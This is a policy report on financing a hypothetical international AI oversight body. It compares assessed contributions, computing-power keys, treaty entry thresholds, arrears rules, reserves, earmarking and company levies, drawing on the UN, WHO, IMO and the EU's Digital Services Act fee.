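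Letting states choose their contributions brings in more from some of them. Brazil raised its contribution from 3 units to 11, or 2.7 per cent, nearly twice its share on the UN scale. But free choice is hard on the poorest countries. A sixteenth of a unit is $46,000 a year on the example body's budget, whereas the UN minimum is $3,000.

UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental institute in Rome that works on private law, also has classes but assigns states to them by their shares of the UN budget. Under the scheme it described in 2019, every state with a share above 4 per cent pays 50 units. Classes like these are simple, but they favour the largest economies. On today's UN scale, the United States, China, Japan and Germany would all owe the same amount, even though the American share is almost four times Germany's.

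The International Maritime Organization (IMO) bases its members' contributions on the activity it regulates, charging them mainly according to the tonnage of the ships on their registers. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands are therefore among its largest payers, although Panama pays 0.086 per cent of the UN budget and the other two pay the minimum of 0.001 per cent each. These countries can afford their IMO contributions because shipowners pay them fees to fly their flags. Tonnage is also hard to hide, because a merchant ship cannot trade without papers stating its size.

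### Charging by computing power

The nearest equivalent for AI would be each state's share of the world's AI computing power, or of the revenue of AI companies. The table below shows roughly how these keys would divide $300 million, using shares that are illustrative, not measured. It assumes that the United States hosts 70 per cent of the computing power, China 15 per cent, the United Arab Emirates 3 per cent, Japan 2 per cent, and Germany and India 1 per cent each. It also assumes that American companies earn 85 per cent of AI revenue, Chinese companies 10 per cent, and companies from each of the other four countries 0.5 per cent.

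| State | UN scale | Computing power | AI company revenue | Half UN scale, half computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $66.0 million | $210 million | $255 million | $138.0 million |
| China | $60.0 million | $45 million | $30 million | $52.5 million |
| Japan | $20.8 million | $6 million | $1.5 million | $13.4 million |
| Germany | $17.1 million | $3 million | $1.5 million | $10.0 million |
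| India | $3.3 million | $3 million | $1.5 million | $3.2 million |
| United Arab Emirates | $1.7 million | $9 million | $1.5 million | $5.4 million |
| All others | $131.1 million | $24 million | $9 million | $77.5 million |

The argument for such a key is that the states where AI companies build and run their systems should pay for monitoring them. These states can also recover the money by taxing the companies, much as Panama collects fees from shipowners. Japan and Germany would save most of what they owe on the UN scale, and so would nearly all countries without large data centres. Countries with many data centres for their size, like the Emirates in this example, would pay more.

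However, the computing-power key assigns most of the budget to the United States, whose government has rejected the whole idea. If the United States stays out, the UN scale still covers 78 per cent of the budget, but the computing-power key covers only 30 per cent. Spreading that shortfall over the remaining members would raise China's share from 15 per cent to 50 per cent. The mixed key would still cover 54 per cent, so it is safer than the computing-power key for a body that cannot count on American membership.

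Governments would also have to agree on which country to charge for computing power. An American company may own chips in the Emirates and rent them to a customer in France. Charging the country that hosts the chips would be easiest to check, because data centres are large and use a lot of electricity, but it might push some of them to states outside the treaty.

Dividing the cost by computing power also gives states a reason to under-report. A government that left 1 per cent of the world's computing power out of its figures would save about $3 million a year. Few governments would hide a data centre for that reason alone, because the saving is very small compared with what a data centre costs. They would have more to gain by arguing over definitions, such as whether military machines count or how old a chip must be before it is excluded. The main harm would be to inspections, because inspectors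 need the same figures to decide where to look. Bills should therefore be based on outside estimates of chip sales and electricity use, and developers' declarations should be used only for inspection. Grouping states into broad classes would also help, because a small understatement would lower a state's bill only if the state were just above a boundary.

### Why large states pay more and want smaller budgets

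The economists Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser explained in *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966) why large members of an alliance tend to pay more than their share when nobody can force the others to contribute. Suppose safety is worth ten times as much to a large state as to its small neighbour. The large state keeps spending until an extra dollar brings it only a dollar of benefit. At that point an extra dollar would bring the neighbour only ten cents of benefit, so the neighbour spends nothing. The large state bears the whole cost but gets ten-elevenths of the benefit. Olson and Zeckhauser found roughly this pattern in NATO in 1964, when members with larger economies tended to spend a larger proportion of their income on defence.

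Later tests gave the theory mixed support. Todd Sandler and John Forbes, in *Burden Sharing, Strategy, and the Design of NATO* (1980), found that the pattern weakened after the late 1960s. They linked this to NATO's growing reliance on conventional forces, which protect the country that pays for them more than they protect its allies. Thomas Plümper and Eric Neumayer, in *Free-riding in Alliances* (2015), found that smaller NATO members did free ride on American spending, but that the smallest did not free ride more than the middle-sized ones.

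Government spending on AI testing doesn't fit the theory so far. The United States' share under the UN scale of assessments is 5.5 times Britain's, but its AI testing institute has a far smaller budget. Large states seem to contribute more only when they want what the money pays for.

Sandler and Forbes's explanation suggests that an institution could attract smaller payers by giving members something that outsiders don't get. The example body could train members' officials or test models on their national languages. Reserving warnings about dangerous systems for members would be unwise, because a system that escapes in a non-member state can attack members too.

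Assessed contributions require small states to pay even if they would rather not, but they also give large payers a reason to hold down the total. If the example body's budget grew by $10 million, the United States would owe another $2.2 million and Burundi another $100. The 129 lowest-paying states would together owe another $173,000, and they would have enough votes for the two-thirds majority that the UN Charter requires on budget questions. Large payers therefore worry that other states will vote for programmes at their expense.

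The United States has long pressed to pay a smaller share of the UN's expenses. *The U.S. Must Increase Diplomatic Pressure*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that wants further cuts, describes early American objections to paying more than 25 per cent and decades of efforts to lower the share further. The United States also wants the UN to spend less overall. It praised the 2026 budget, which abolishes 2,900 posts, and expects more reform proposals for 2027 and 2028, IISD reported.

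The ITU has charged 318,000 francs per unit since 2006, and in June 2025 its council provisionally kept that price for 2028 to 2031, according to an ITU circular. Its income can still grow if states choose more units, but a body with fixed shares cannot raise more money this way. If the example body's budget stayed at $300 million for 20 years while prices rose by 2 per cent a year, it would then buy only what $202 million buys today. The founding treaty could make the budget rise automatically with inflation, so that states could cut it only by a vote.

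A few large contributors can seriously harm an institution even without a vote. The United States and China provide 45 per cent of the IAEA's budget, according to APLN's *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*, and both have increasingly paid late.

### Starting only when enough states have joined

A treaty can reduce free riding at the outset by taking effect only when enough states have joined. The founding agreement of the International Monetary Fund, for example, came into force only once governments responsible for 65 per cent of the Fund's planned capital had signed.

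In the earlier ten-state example, a state could come out $27 ahead by letting the other nine pay. If the treaty needs all ten members to take effect, a state that refuses to join gets nothing because the body never opens, while joining leaves it $20 ahead.

A threshold of eight would be easier to reach but would let two states free-ride. Each of the eight members would gain $14, while the two states outside would each gain $24 without paying. Every state would want to be one of those two, so each would have a reason to wait for others to join.

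The last state needed to bring a treaty into effect can also demand concessions. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change could take effect only when developed countries responsible for 55 per cent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions had ratified it. After the United States refused, the treaty could not take effect without Russia. Russia ratified it in 2004, after the European Union agreed to terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization. The nuclear test ban treaty gives holdouts even more power, because all 44 states named in it must ratify before it takes effect.

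The threshold for opening the example body could be a percentage of the UN scale. A threshold above 78 per cent would let the United States stop the body from opening by not joining. At 75 per cent the body could open without the United States, but China, Japan, Germany, Britain and France could each then block it. A 50 per cent threshold would be safer. If the United States and China both stayed out, the remaining states would still hold 58 per cent, and none of them could block the opening alone.

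The states that signed the September call could not reach even a 50 per cent threshold on their own. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign, and together they account for 57.9 per cent of the UN scale, which leaves 42.1 per cent for all other countries. The signatories would reach the threshold if China joined, or if Japan joined along with Britain, France or India.

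The treaty would also have to set how much the first members pay. If states making up half of the UN scale joined and had to raise the full $300 million, each would owe roughly double its normal share, and Germany's bill would rise from $17 million to about $34 million. That would discourage states from joining early. If they paid only their normal shares, the body would start with $150 million, enough for the scientific panel, the incident registry, standards and a smaller testing programme. Each new member's contribution would then pay for inspections instead of lowering existing members' bills.

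## When states pay late, attach conditions or leave

An assessed contribution is a legal debt, but an international organisation has hardly any way to collect it from a state that refuses to pay. Most states pay anyway. Business Standard's *India flags high unpaid UN dues, raises concern over 2026 liquidity crunch* (2026) reports that 141 of the UN's 193 members had paid their dues for the year in full by 30 September 2026. The UN still nearly ran out of money that year, mainly because of the United States.

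### How the UN ran short of cash

In 2025 the UN collected only 76.7 per cent of the year's contributions to its regular budget. Unpaid contributions totalled $1.56 billion at the end of the year, more than double the figure a year earlier, according to Massoud's *UN warns of risk of 'imminent financial collapse'* (2026). The International Peace Institute's *Financing the United Nations Secretariat* (2020) attributes an earlier cash shortage, in 2019 and 2020, to late payment and non-payment, with the United States and Brazil owing the most.

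In January 2026, Secretary-General Guterres wrote to members that some states had formally announced that they would not pay. A UN official told reporters that this is far more dangerous than late payment. When money is late, the UN slows its spending and speeds up again once the money arrives. It cannot borrow from banks, and salaries take about 70 per cent of the regular budget, so there isn't much spending it can slow.

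By the end of April, members owed the UN's regular budget $2.8 billion, including debts from earlier years. The United States owed $2.04 billion of this, China $429 million and Japan $152 million. According to the United Nations' *Member States Must Pay Assessed Contributions in Full, on Time* (2026), 106 members had already paid in full, a 20-year high for the time of year. Even so, the UN had enough cash to meet its legal obligations only until mid-August.

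A UN rule made the shortage worse. The UN had to return any unspent budget to members as credits against later bills, even when it had underspent because members hadn't paid. Every member received these credits, including those that had paid nothing, according to PassBlue's *The UN Chief’s Plan to Ease the Organization’s Cash Crunch* (2026). The OECD and NATO return only money they actually have.

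If the example body copied the old UN rule and the United States never paid its $66 million, the body would collect $234 million in the first year and spend all of it. Under the rule, the missing $66 million would count as unspent, so the next year's bills would total only $234 million, although the approved work still cost $300 million. The United States would then leave its 22 per cent share of that smaller total unpaid too.

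| Year | Total of members' bills | Income under the old UN rule | Income if the body returns only real surpluses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $300 million | $234 million | $234 million |
| 2 | $234 million | $183 million | $234 million |
| 3 | $183 million | $142 million | $234 million |

The UN's credits took longer to reach members than this simple version assumes, but the sums were large. Without a change, the UN would have had to give back about $1.3 billion in 2027 that it had never collected. Guterres had already proposed suspending the credits, but members put off a decision, according to UN News' *UN faces ‘race to bankruptcy’ as Guterres unveils sharply reduced 2026 budget* (2025). Global Issues' *UN scraps rule forcing it to repay money it never received* (2026) reported that members agreed on 30 June 2026 to a four-year trial in which the UN returns unspent money only when it has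 the cash. The founders of an AI body could put the same rule in its treaty at no cost.

The new rule prevented a future loss but brought in no money. The day after the vote, the UN's finance chief, Chandramouli Ramanathan, said, "We don't have cash beyond August." The Hitavada's *'UN risks going broke by Aug end'* (2026) also reported that he planned to stop other payments so that the September meeting of world leaders could go ahead. China then paid its full $641.4 million on 1 September, and the United States paid $725 million two weeks later. At the end of that month, arrears on the regular budget were still $1.46 billion, and one state owed more than 90 per cent of them. States owed another $4.1 billion to the separate peacekeeping budget.

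Meanwhile, the UN had cut its regular budget for 2026 to $3.45 billion, 7 per cent less than in 2025 according to The Hitavada and 9 per cent less according to the Dag Hammarskjöld Foundation (2026), which also counted a 21 per cent reduction in posts. Global Issues' *‘Need for UN has never been greater,’ UN chief says* (2026) reported that the UN had cut 3,116 posts by October and that Guterres proposed a budget for 2027 that was another 1.2 per cent lower. Peacekeeping missions were cutting their spending by 15 per cent.

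Budget cuts are a poor remedy for non-payment because they also reduce the bills of states that do pay. If an organisation cuts its budget by 7 per cent and a state with a 22 per cent share still pays nothing, the organisation's income falls to 73 per cent of the old budget (0.93 × 0.78). It has less work to pay for, but its income is still 22 per cent below its new budget.

### Why the loss of a vote deters so little

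Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a member loses its vote in the General Assembly when its arrears reach the amount it owed for the previous two full years. The Assembly can still let the member vote if reasons beyond its control prevented it from paying.

This rule lets a state owe a great deal without losing its vote. If the example body had the same rule, the United States could pay nothing for almost two years, run up a debt of just under $132 million and then start paying $66 million a year. It would keep its vote without ever having to repay the old debt.

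The American payment of September 2026 fits this pattern. According to NDTV's *UN's Next Chief Faces Wars, Divisions, And An Empty Bank Account* (2026), it removed the immediate threat to the United States' Assembly vote in 2027 but left the country owing $1.31 billion. Article 19 may well have brought in some of the $725 million. If so, it limited how far the United States fell behind without making it pay in full.

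The lost vote also matters little to a powerful state. It is one vote of 193, and most Assembly resolutions are not binding. The United States would keep its Security Council seat and its veto, since Article 19 applies only to the Assembly. It could easily pay and was able to stay below the limit, while Venezuela has lost its vote over a much smaller debt. Venezuela owed about $38 million for earlier years in January 2026, and the UN didn't expect to receive the money because of sanctions and the country's lack of funds, Massoud reported.

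*Financing the United Nations* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) pointed out that only the member states can change Article 19. The article is part of the UN Charter, so changing it requires the consent of all five permanent members of the Security Council, including the United States. An AI body could start with a stricter rule, under which a state loses its vote and any seat on the board once its payments are a year behind. But if the body allows too little time, states with slow budget procedures will lose their votes by accident, and a state that has lost its vote has less reason to pay the next bill.

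Large debtors have also used their arrears to bargain. In 1999, when the United States was close to losing its Assembly vote, Congress offered $926 million towards the country's debts on several conditions, including that the UN reduce the American share of the regular budget from 25 to 22 per cent. The other members agreed to the reduction in December 2000. In the example body's budget, the same concession would save the United States $9 million a year as a reward for withholding its money.

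### The World Health Organization and its donors

Voluntary contributions let donors set conditions without breaking any rule. The World Health Organization (WHO), for example, has come to depend on them. Around 1970, roughly four-fifths of its money came from assessed contributions. By the early 1990s they provided less than half, and in 2020–21 about 16 per cent.

For years, WHO's members refused to let their assessed contributions grow in real terms, and they later froze them in cash terms. Meanwhile, governments and private donors, including the Gates Foundation, gave increasing amounts for particular diseases and projects. WHO therefore grew much larger, but it could not move most of the new money to where its staff thought it was needed.

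The effect of earmarking was clearest in emergencies. WHO's budget for responding to outbreaks and crises fell from $469 million in 2012–13 to $228 million in 2014–15, the period in which Ebola spread through West Africa. WHO still had plenty of money for polio, which donors wanted to eradicate. WHO responded slowly to Ebola partly because it misjudged the outbreak, but earmarking also made it harder to shift money once the mistake was clear.

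An earmarked programme may also have only one donor. The United States alone paid for WHO's network of more than 700 measles and rubella laboratories, which cost about $8 million a year. When American funding stopped in 2025, the network was at risk, although the sum was tiny compared with WHO's total budget. An AI body could face the same risk if one government paid for all its tests of whether models help people make biological weapons.

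The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, found a similar shift across the UN system. It concluded that tightly earmarked funding has given major donors, especially Western ones, disproportionate influence. That is a drawback, but banning earmarking could reduce the institution's income. Some WHO donors would have given less, or nothing, to a general fund, and children would have gone without polio vaccine.

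In 2022 WHO's members agreed to raise assessed contributions in steps to half of the organisation's 2022–23 base budget, which excludes polio eradication and emergency appeals. They hoped to reach that level by 2030–31 at the latest. Assessed contributions rose by 20 per cent for 2024–25. In May 2025 members approved another 20 per cent rise for 2026–27, even though many were cutting foreign aid.

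Two increases of 20 per cent raised the two-year total of WHO's assessed contributions from about $957 million to $1.38 billion, still well short of the target of about $2.2 billion. The second increase came just as WHO was losing its largest payer, the United States, which had a 22 per cent share. If nobody covers that share, income from assessed contributions will be 1.20 × 0.78, or 94 per cent, of what it was before the second increase, even though the other members each pay a fifth more.

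President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the World Health Organization (WHO) on his first day back in office in January 2025. When it joined in 1948, the United States had reserved the right to leave, provided it gave a year's notice and met its financial obligations for the current year. It left in January 2026 without paying its contributions for 2024 and 2025, about $260 million in total. WHO's lawyers hold that it still owes the money, according to The Nation (Thailand)'s *What happens if the UN goes bankrupt?* (2026).

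The notice period protected WHO's voluntary income even less. The United States had given WHO about $1.3 billion in 2022–23, most of it voluntary, and could stop the voluntary payments at once. WHO cut its planned base budget for 2026–27 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion and merged its 76 headquarters departments into 34. As of November 2025, it expected to lose 2,371 of its 9,401 posts, about a quarter, by mid-2026.

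### Leaving is sometimes easier to plan for

WHO was one of many institutions the United States decided to leave. In early January 2026, it announced its withdrawal from 66 international bodies, 31 of them connected to the UN. The list included the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the usual model for a scientific panel on AI. China responded by declaring its support for the UN, according to a report linked in Macao News' *The UN is on the verge of financial collapse* (2026).

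American officials said they would concentrate instead on standard-setting bodies where the United States competes with China, such as the International Telecommunication Union. That is mildly encouraging for an AI body with a standards programme, because the United States might fund it in order to influence technical rules. It might still refuse to fund inspections of its companies.

A member that leaves can be easier to budget for than one that stays and doesn't pay. The organisation can divide a departed member's share among the remaining members, as UNIDO did. But if a member assessed at 22 per cent stays and doesn't pay, its share remains on the scale of assessments, and the organisation goes on approving programmes with money it is unlikely to receive.

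The example body's treaty could deal with this by excluding any state more than a year behind from the next scale. The state would still owe its debt, but the other members would cover the running costs. If the United States stopped paying, the others would owe as much as if it had never joined. With China's share capped at 22 per cent, Germany's bill would rise from $17 million to $23 million. Germany would have good reason to resent this, and some members might stop paying as well. Limiting the yearly increase to, say, 10 per cent would make the rule easier to accept but leave part of the shortfall uncovered.

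### Pledging money in rounds

Some international funds hold a replenishment every few years instead of charging annual assessments. At this meeting, donors promise money for the next period. The organisation can then plan several years ahead, and each government can see what the others have promised before it commits.

The most successful example is probably the Multilateral Fund of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out ozone-destroying chemicals. Since the early 1990s, the Fund has paid developing countries' extra costs of switching to other chemicals. Its budget for 2024 to 2026 is $965 million, or about $322 million a year, slightly more than the example body would need.

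Before each three-year round, an expert panel estimates how much the next stage of the phase-out will cost. Governments then negotiate the total but largely not how it is split, because the developed countries divide it in proportion to their shares on the UN scale. The Fund's executive committee has seven members from developed countries and seven from developing ones. If they cannot reach consensus, a decision needs a majority in each group, so donors can't decide alone how to spend the money.

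The donors also had unusually strong reasons to pay. The treaty linked developing countries' ability to meet their obligations to the money they received, so a donor that underpaid would have got less protection for the ozone layer. Chemical companies in the donor countries sold the substitutes for the controlled chemicals. States had a reason to join the treaty because members could not trade those chemicals with non-members.

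An AI inspectorate has fewer of these advantages. Inspectors need salaries every year, whereas a factory does not have to replace its equipment every year. Most developing countries also have no dangerous AI laboratory to close, so paying them would not measurably reduce risk. The Fund's method would still be useful to the example body. Independent experts could estimate the cost of three years' work, and members could divide it using a scale agreed in advance.

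Without agreed shares, a funding round can fall far short of its target. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria has a long record of results and well-organised supporters, yet in November 2025 donors pledged only $11.3 billion of the $18 billion it sought. If the example body raised the same proportion, it would have 63 per cent of its budget, or $189 million a year.

### The proposed Global Fund for AI

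The UN has already proposed a fund for AI on this voluntary model. The fund would help poorer countries use AI and would not inspect developers. It would pay for computing power, data, training, national strategies and countries' participation in international cooperation. The UN Secretary-General's report A/79/966, *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), sets out the options.

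Gifts from governments and foundations would provide most of the money, starting with $1 billion to $3 billion. Guterres also suggested that large technology platforms donate between 0.01 and 0.05 per cent of the value of certain transactions. To raise $300 million a year, a group of platforms would need $3 trillion in eligible transactions at the lower rate or $600 billion at the higher one. The report compares this with a charge on airline tickets that has raised over $2.5 billion for global health since 2006. But passengers have to pay that charge where governments impose it, whereas a technology company could stop donating after a bad quarter.

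The other options include small donations from digital-asset exchanges, joint financing with development banks, and debt relief for countries that invest the savings in AI. These could help build a data centre in a poor country. They are less suitable for a safety body because it has nothing to sell and could not repay a loan.

A safety body would benefit more if donor states signed legally binding pledges for 10 to 20 years and a bank sold bonds backed by those pledges. The vaccine alliance Gavi raised money early in this way. If a few states together promised the example body $10 million a year for ten years, and investors wanted 4 per cent interest, the bonds would raise about $81 million at once, and the states would pay $100 million in total. This is an expensive way to pay salaries, since the money runs out while the repayments continue, but it could fill a reserve before the body's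 first crisis.

UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Guterres set a $3 billion target for a global AI fund and called it less than one per cent of a single technology company's annual revenue. In July, a year after the UN published its options for the fund, he told a conference in Shanghai that he would soon present recommendations. Eastleigh Voice's account of the speech, *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*, mentions no pledges. His own report had warned that several other AI funds had announced large sums without saying clearly where the money would come from.

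### How long a reserve lasts

A reserve is the simplest defence against a missing payment. If a body keeps up its spending and everyone else pays on time, the reserve lasts 12*R* ÷ *M* months, where *R* is the reserve and *M* is the yearly income lost. The table applies this formula to the example body under the cost-sharing methods described earlier. The "mixed key" divides half the costs among states by the UN scale and half by their computing power, using the same illustrative shares as before.

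| Reserve | US stops, UN scale ($66m a year) | US and China stop, UN scale ($126m) | US stops, mixed key ($138m) | US stops, computing-power key ($210m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1.8 months | 1.0 month | 0.9 months | 0.6 months |
| $25 million | 4.5 months | 2.4 months | 2.2 months | 1.4 months |
| $75 million | 13.6 months | 7.1 months | 6.5 months | 4.3 months |
| $150 million | 27.3 months | 14.3 months | 13.0 months | 8.6 months |

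If the United States stopped paying, the example body's $10 million reserve would run out in less than two months. A reserve of $75 million, equal to three months' spending, would last over a year, which is about long enough for members to agree on a new scale of contributions. If the body also immediately cut its spending by $30 million a year, the larger reserve would last 25 months.

Building up $75 million would take seven and a half years at $10 million a year. Charging each state a quarter of a year's contribution when it joins would be quicker. For Germany, that would be about $4.3 million.

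A reserve can cover missing contributions only for a while, and members can use it up on ordinary shortages before a serious one arrives. The UN began 2026 with no liquidity reserves, according to Hindustan Times' *At United Nations, people were fetching shawls* (2026). A treaty could require members to refill the reserve within two years of using it, but the state that caused the shortage would probably not pay its share of the refill either.

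### Other defences

Late payment can empty a reserve even if every state eventually pays. Suppose the United States and China pay the example body in September, while the others pay on 1 January. The body starts the year with $174 million, spends $25 million a month and runs out at the end of July. It needs a reserve of $26 million to reach 1 September.

Charging interest on late payments could bring some of this money in sooner. At 6 per cent a year, China would owe another $2.4 million if it paid its $60 million eight months late. This might persuade a finance ministry that was merely slow, but a state that refuses to pay its bill will ignore the interest too. The example body could also remove one reason for delay by starting its financial year in October. Since the early 1980s, the United States has generally paid each year's UN dues from the American budget that begins in October of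 that year.

Multi-year pledges protect against a donor government changing its mind, though often less than they appear to. Many legislatures approve spending one year at a time, so a minister's five-year promise may depend on four more votes. Binding pledges like those behind Gavi's bonds are more reliable, but fewer states will sign them. The example body should therefore fund permanent staff from assessed contributions and binding pledges, and use other pledges for work it can stop, such as an extra research project.

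Suspending benefits works only if the debtor values them. The World Trade Organization, for example, does not let representatives of members more than a year behind on their contributions chair its committees. The example body could withhold senior posts, training places and votes on standards. It should keep inspecting the debtor's AI developers and sending the debtor urgent warnings about dangerous systems, because the other members would lose protection if it stopped either. The debtor might also welcome an end to inspections.

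Limits on earmarking protect an organisation's freedom to choose its own work. The example body could cap earmarked money at, say, 20 per cent of its budget ($60 million) and bar any donor from providing more than half of a programme's funding. It could also require donors to pay their share of overheads. Administration takes 13 per cent of its budget, so a $20 million testing project should need about $2.7 million for administration. If a donor added only 7 per cent, or $1.4 million, the other members would have to cover the remaining $1.3 million.

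Such limits are easy to keep while assessed contributions arrive on time. If the United States stopped paying and another government offered $66 million for tests of its rivals' models, the example body would have to choose between breaking its own limit and laying off staff.

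## Designing a levy on technology companies

A levy on companies is easier to enforce than contributions from states, because a court can order a company to pay. Designing the levy is harder than enforcing it. Its designers have to choose which companies pay, what quantity to base the levy on, what rate to set, and whether that rate stays fixed or changes each year with the overseer's costs.

### Which companies pay

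A levy on every company that uses AI would be expensive to collect, and an inspectorate would have no reason to visit most of the payers, so legislators set a threshold. The EU charges a levy to online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users there. New York's RAISE Act, a state law on frontier AI that takes effect in January 2027, is aimed at developers that have used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The revenue test includes affiliates, so a rich group can't avoid it by putting its model in a new subsidiary.

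A developer can plan its training to stay just below a computing-power threshold. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about 6 × *N* × *D* operations, where *N* is the number of adjustable values in the model and *D* is the number of tokens (chunks of text, each about three-quarters of a word) in the training data. If the threshold is 10²⁶ operations, a model with a trillion adjustable values trained on 20 trillion tokens exceeds it, at 1.2 × 10²⁶. Training the same model on 16 trillion tokens takes 0.96 × 10²⁶ operations, which is below the threshold, and the model may be almost as capable.

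Whether a levy keeps companies small, as critics claim, depends partly on the size of the charge. If the rate is 0.22 per cent of all revenue and the threshold is $500 million, a company that reaches the threshold owes $1.1 million. It would be unlikely to turn customers away to avoid that charge, but it might delay a few invoices until January to stay below the threshold for the year. Charging only the revenue above the threshold removes the sudden increase, so a company with revenue of $510 million would owe $22,000.

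Companies have more reason to avoid a threshold that also brings new duties. Legal 500's *European General Court Addresses User Calculations Under The Digital Services Act* (2026) describes a dispute over Stripchat, an adult video platform. Its owner reported 31 million monthly users in the EU, after subtracting 49 per cent of visitors because they had looked at only one page. The European Commission counted 62 million, arguing that the visitor data already excluded most one-page visitors. The owner later recalculated the figure as 37 million. The EU's General Court upheld the Commission's decision in October 2026.

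Both of Stripchat's figures were below 45 million, and the Commission's was well above it. The case is good evidence that companies will fight over how to measure a threshold, but not that they stop growing to stay under one. The fee was also only one of many legal duties that Stripchat was contesting.

### Choosing what to charge

Six quantities could serve as the levy base. Each one is open to a different kind of avoidance.

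| Levy base | How to measure it | How a company could reduce its bill | Whom it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Audited accounts | Book AI income under other products | Companies that give AI away or use it internally |
| Profit | Audited accounts | Spend more, or move profit to an affiliate | Loss-making and fast-growing companies |
| Users | Company logs or outside audience estimates | Exclude inactive visitors | Companies that sell to businesses |
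| Computing power | Chip purchases, electricity, cloud bills | Rent chips through another company | Developers that need fewer chips |
| Tokens | Billing logs | Change how the software divides text | Sellers of expensive models |
| Number of models | Register of releases | Call a new model an update | Large companies with few releases |

The number of users is a particularly poor basis for an AI levy. If two developers have the same revenue, but one has 600 million consumers and the other serves 30 million office workers, a levy based on user numbers would charge the first $286 million of the example body's $300 million budget and the second $14 million. It would also be hard to say who the user is when one company's AI agent sends requests to another's.

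### The EU's fee on large platforms

The European Commission already charges the largest online services an annual fee to cover the cost of supervising them under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/1127* (2023) sets out the method for calculating the fee.

By 30 June, the Commission publishes an estimate of its costs for the next year, and it divides the total among the services by

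*C* × *UT* ÷ (sum of *UT* for all services)

where *C* is the total cost, *U* rises with the number of users and *T* is the fraction of the year for which the service counts as very large. A service with 45 to 54.9 million monthly users has a *U* of 1, and each further 10 million adds 0.2. Companies send in their accounts by the end of August, see a provisional bill in September and pay by 31 December. The Commission therefore has the whole year's money before the year begins.

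A company's fee cannot exceed 0.05 per cent of its group's worldwide profit in the previous year. A company that made a loss pays nothing, however many users it has, and the others pay its share. The table shows how this works for three imaginary companies when supervision costs €60 million.

| Company | Monthly users | Share by users | Group profit | Highest possible fee | Final fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
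| A | 50 million | €10 million | €24 billion | €12 million | €12 million |
| B | 100 million | €20 million | Loss | €0 | €0 |
| C | 150 million | €30 million | €100 billion | €50 million | €48 million |

A and C cover B's €20 million in the ratio 1 to 3, which would raise A's payment to €15 million and C's to €45 million. But A can't pay more than €12 million, so C also pays the remaining €3 million. C then pays €48 million, or 80 per cent of the cost, though it has only half of the users.

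Before the rules were final, CCIA (2023), a trade association whose members include large platforms, asked the Commission not to make companies cover amounts above other companies' caps, and to distinguish a service from the group that owns it. The Commission kept both rules. They are unfair to C in one sense, but without the first the Commission would have been €20 million short in this example, and without the second a profitable group could run its platform at a loss and pay nothing. The Commission also presumes that a company that doesn't supply its accounts is below its cap, so withholding them doesn't lower its levy.

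A profit cap would work badly for the example body. With a cap of 0.05 per cent of profits, it could raise $300 million only from companies with combined profits of at least $600 billion. Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft and Meta together made just under $300 billion in profit in their 2025 financial years, so they would pay at most just under $150 million between them. A frontier developer that spends all its income on chips and staff would pay nothing, although its rapid growth may be the main reason for inspecting it.

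The fee has nevertheless been a reliable source of money. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) states that the Commission charged companies €54.8 million ($64 million) in 2025 for its work in 2026, and that every company paid on time. The UN, by comparison, collected 76.7 per cent of its regular contributions for 2025. Some of the companies paid while suing the Commission over the fees. The Commission listed eleven pending cases, brought by the owners of Facebook, TikTok, Google and Amazon's store, among others.

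### What the court objected to

The General Court annulled the first fee decisions for Meta and TikTok in September 2025. The two companies had called the method flawed and the resulting fees disproportionate (Insurance Journal, 2025). The fees were small for companies of this size. Meta expected a bill of €11 million for 2024 (Brussels Signal, *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees*, 2025).

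The platforms counted their users in different ways, and some wanted to keep their figures confidential, so the Commission used one method for every platform, based on estimates from two outside companies, Sensor Tower and Similarweb. TikTok argued that the Commission should have used the platforms' own figures.

In *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025), the General Court accepted the use of a common method to estimate the size of each service, because the fee depends on each service's size relative to the others and the Commission had reason to doubt that the companies' own counts were consistent. If the method overestimated every platform by 10 per cent, each company's fee would stay the same.

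The Commission mistakenly put the method in an annex to each company's bill. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2025), the method was an essential part of the fee and belonged in a delegated act, a type of regulation that the European Parliament and the member states can block. The court found no error in the companies' obligation to pay and left the fees in place for up to 12 months after its judgment becomes final.

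The Commission has been slow to repair the rules. In May 2025, before the judgment, Newman (2025) reported in *Platforms to see EU Digital Services Act 'supervisory' fee rule change* that the Commission intended to propose a change by the end of June. The Commission appealed against the Meta ruling on 20 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission filed appeal against General Court judgment concerning Digital Services Act*, and has also appealed in TikTok's case. The 12 months don't start until the appeals end. The Commission's fee estimate of June 2026 still cited only the 2023 regulation, and in November Legal 500 reported that the Commission had not yet adopted a delegated act on how to count users.

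An AI levy could fail in the same way. If its founders agree to charge "AI revenue" and leave the definition to the overseer's staff, the first large bill will probably end up in court. The definition should be in the treaty or in rules that members formally adopt before the first bill goes out.

### Charging revenue

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, recovers the cost of enforcing the Online Safety Act by charging companies a percentage of their revenue, so loss-making companies pay too. The charge applies to companies with at least £250 million a year in worldwide revenue from the parts of their services that the Act covers, unless their revenue from Britain is below £10 million. Ofcom sets the rate each year to cover its costs, and its early estimates were between 0.02 and 0.03 per cent. At 0.025 per cent, a company with £250 million in revenue would owe £62,500.

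Basing the levy on worldwide revenue makes it pointless for a company to book British sales in Ireland. But it can take a large share of the British revenue of a company that does little business in Britain. A company that earns £10 billion worldwide and £11 million in Britain would owe £2.5 million at the same rate, or 23 per cent of its British revenue, but it would owe nothing if it earned £9 million in Britain. An international levy could avoid this by charging worldwide revenue once, if the states can agree on who collects it.

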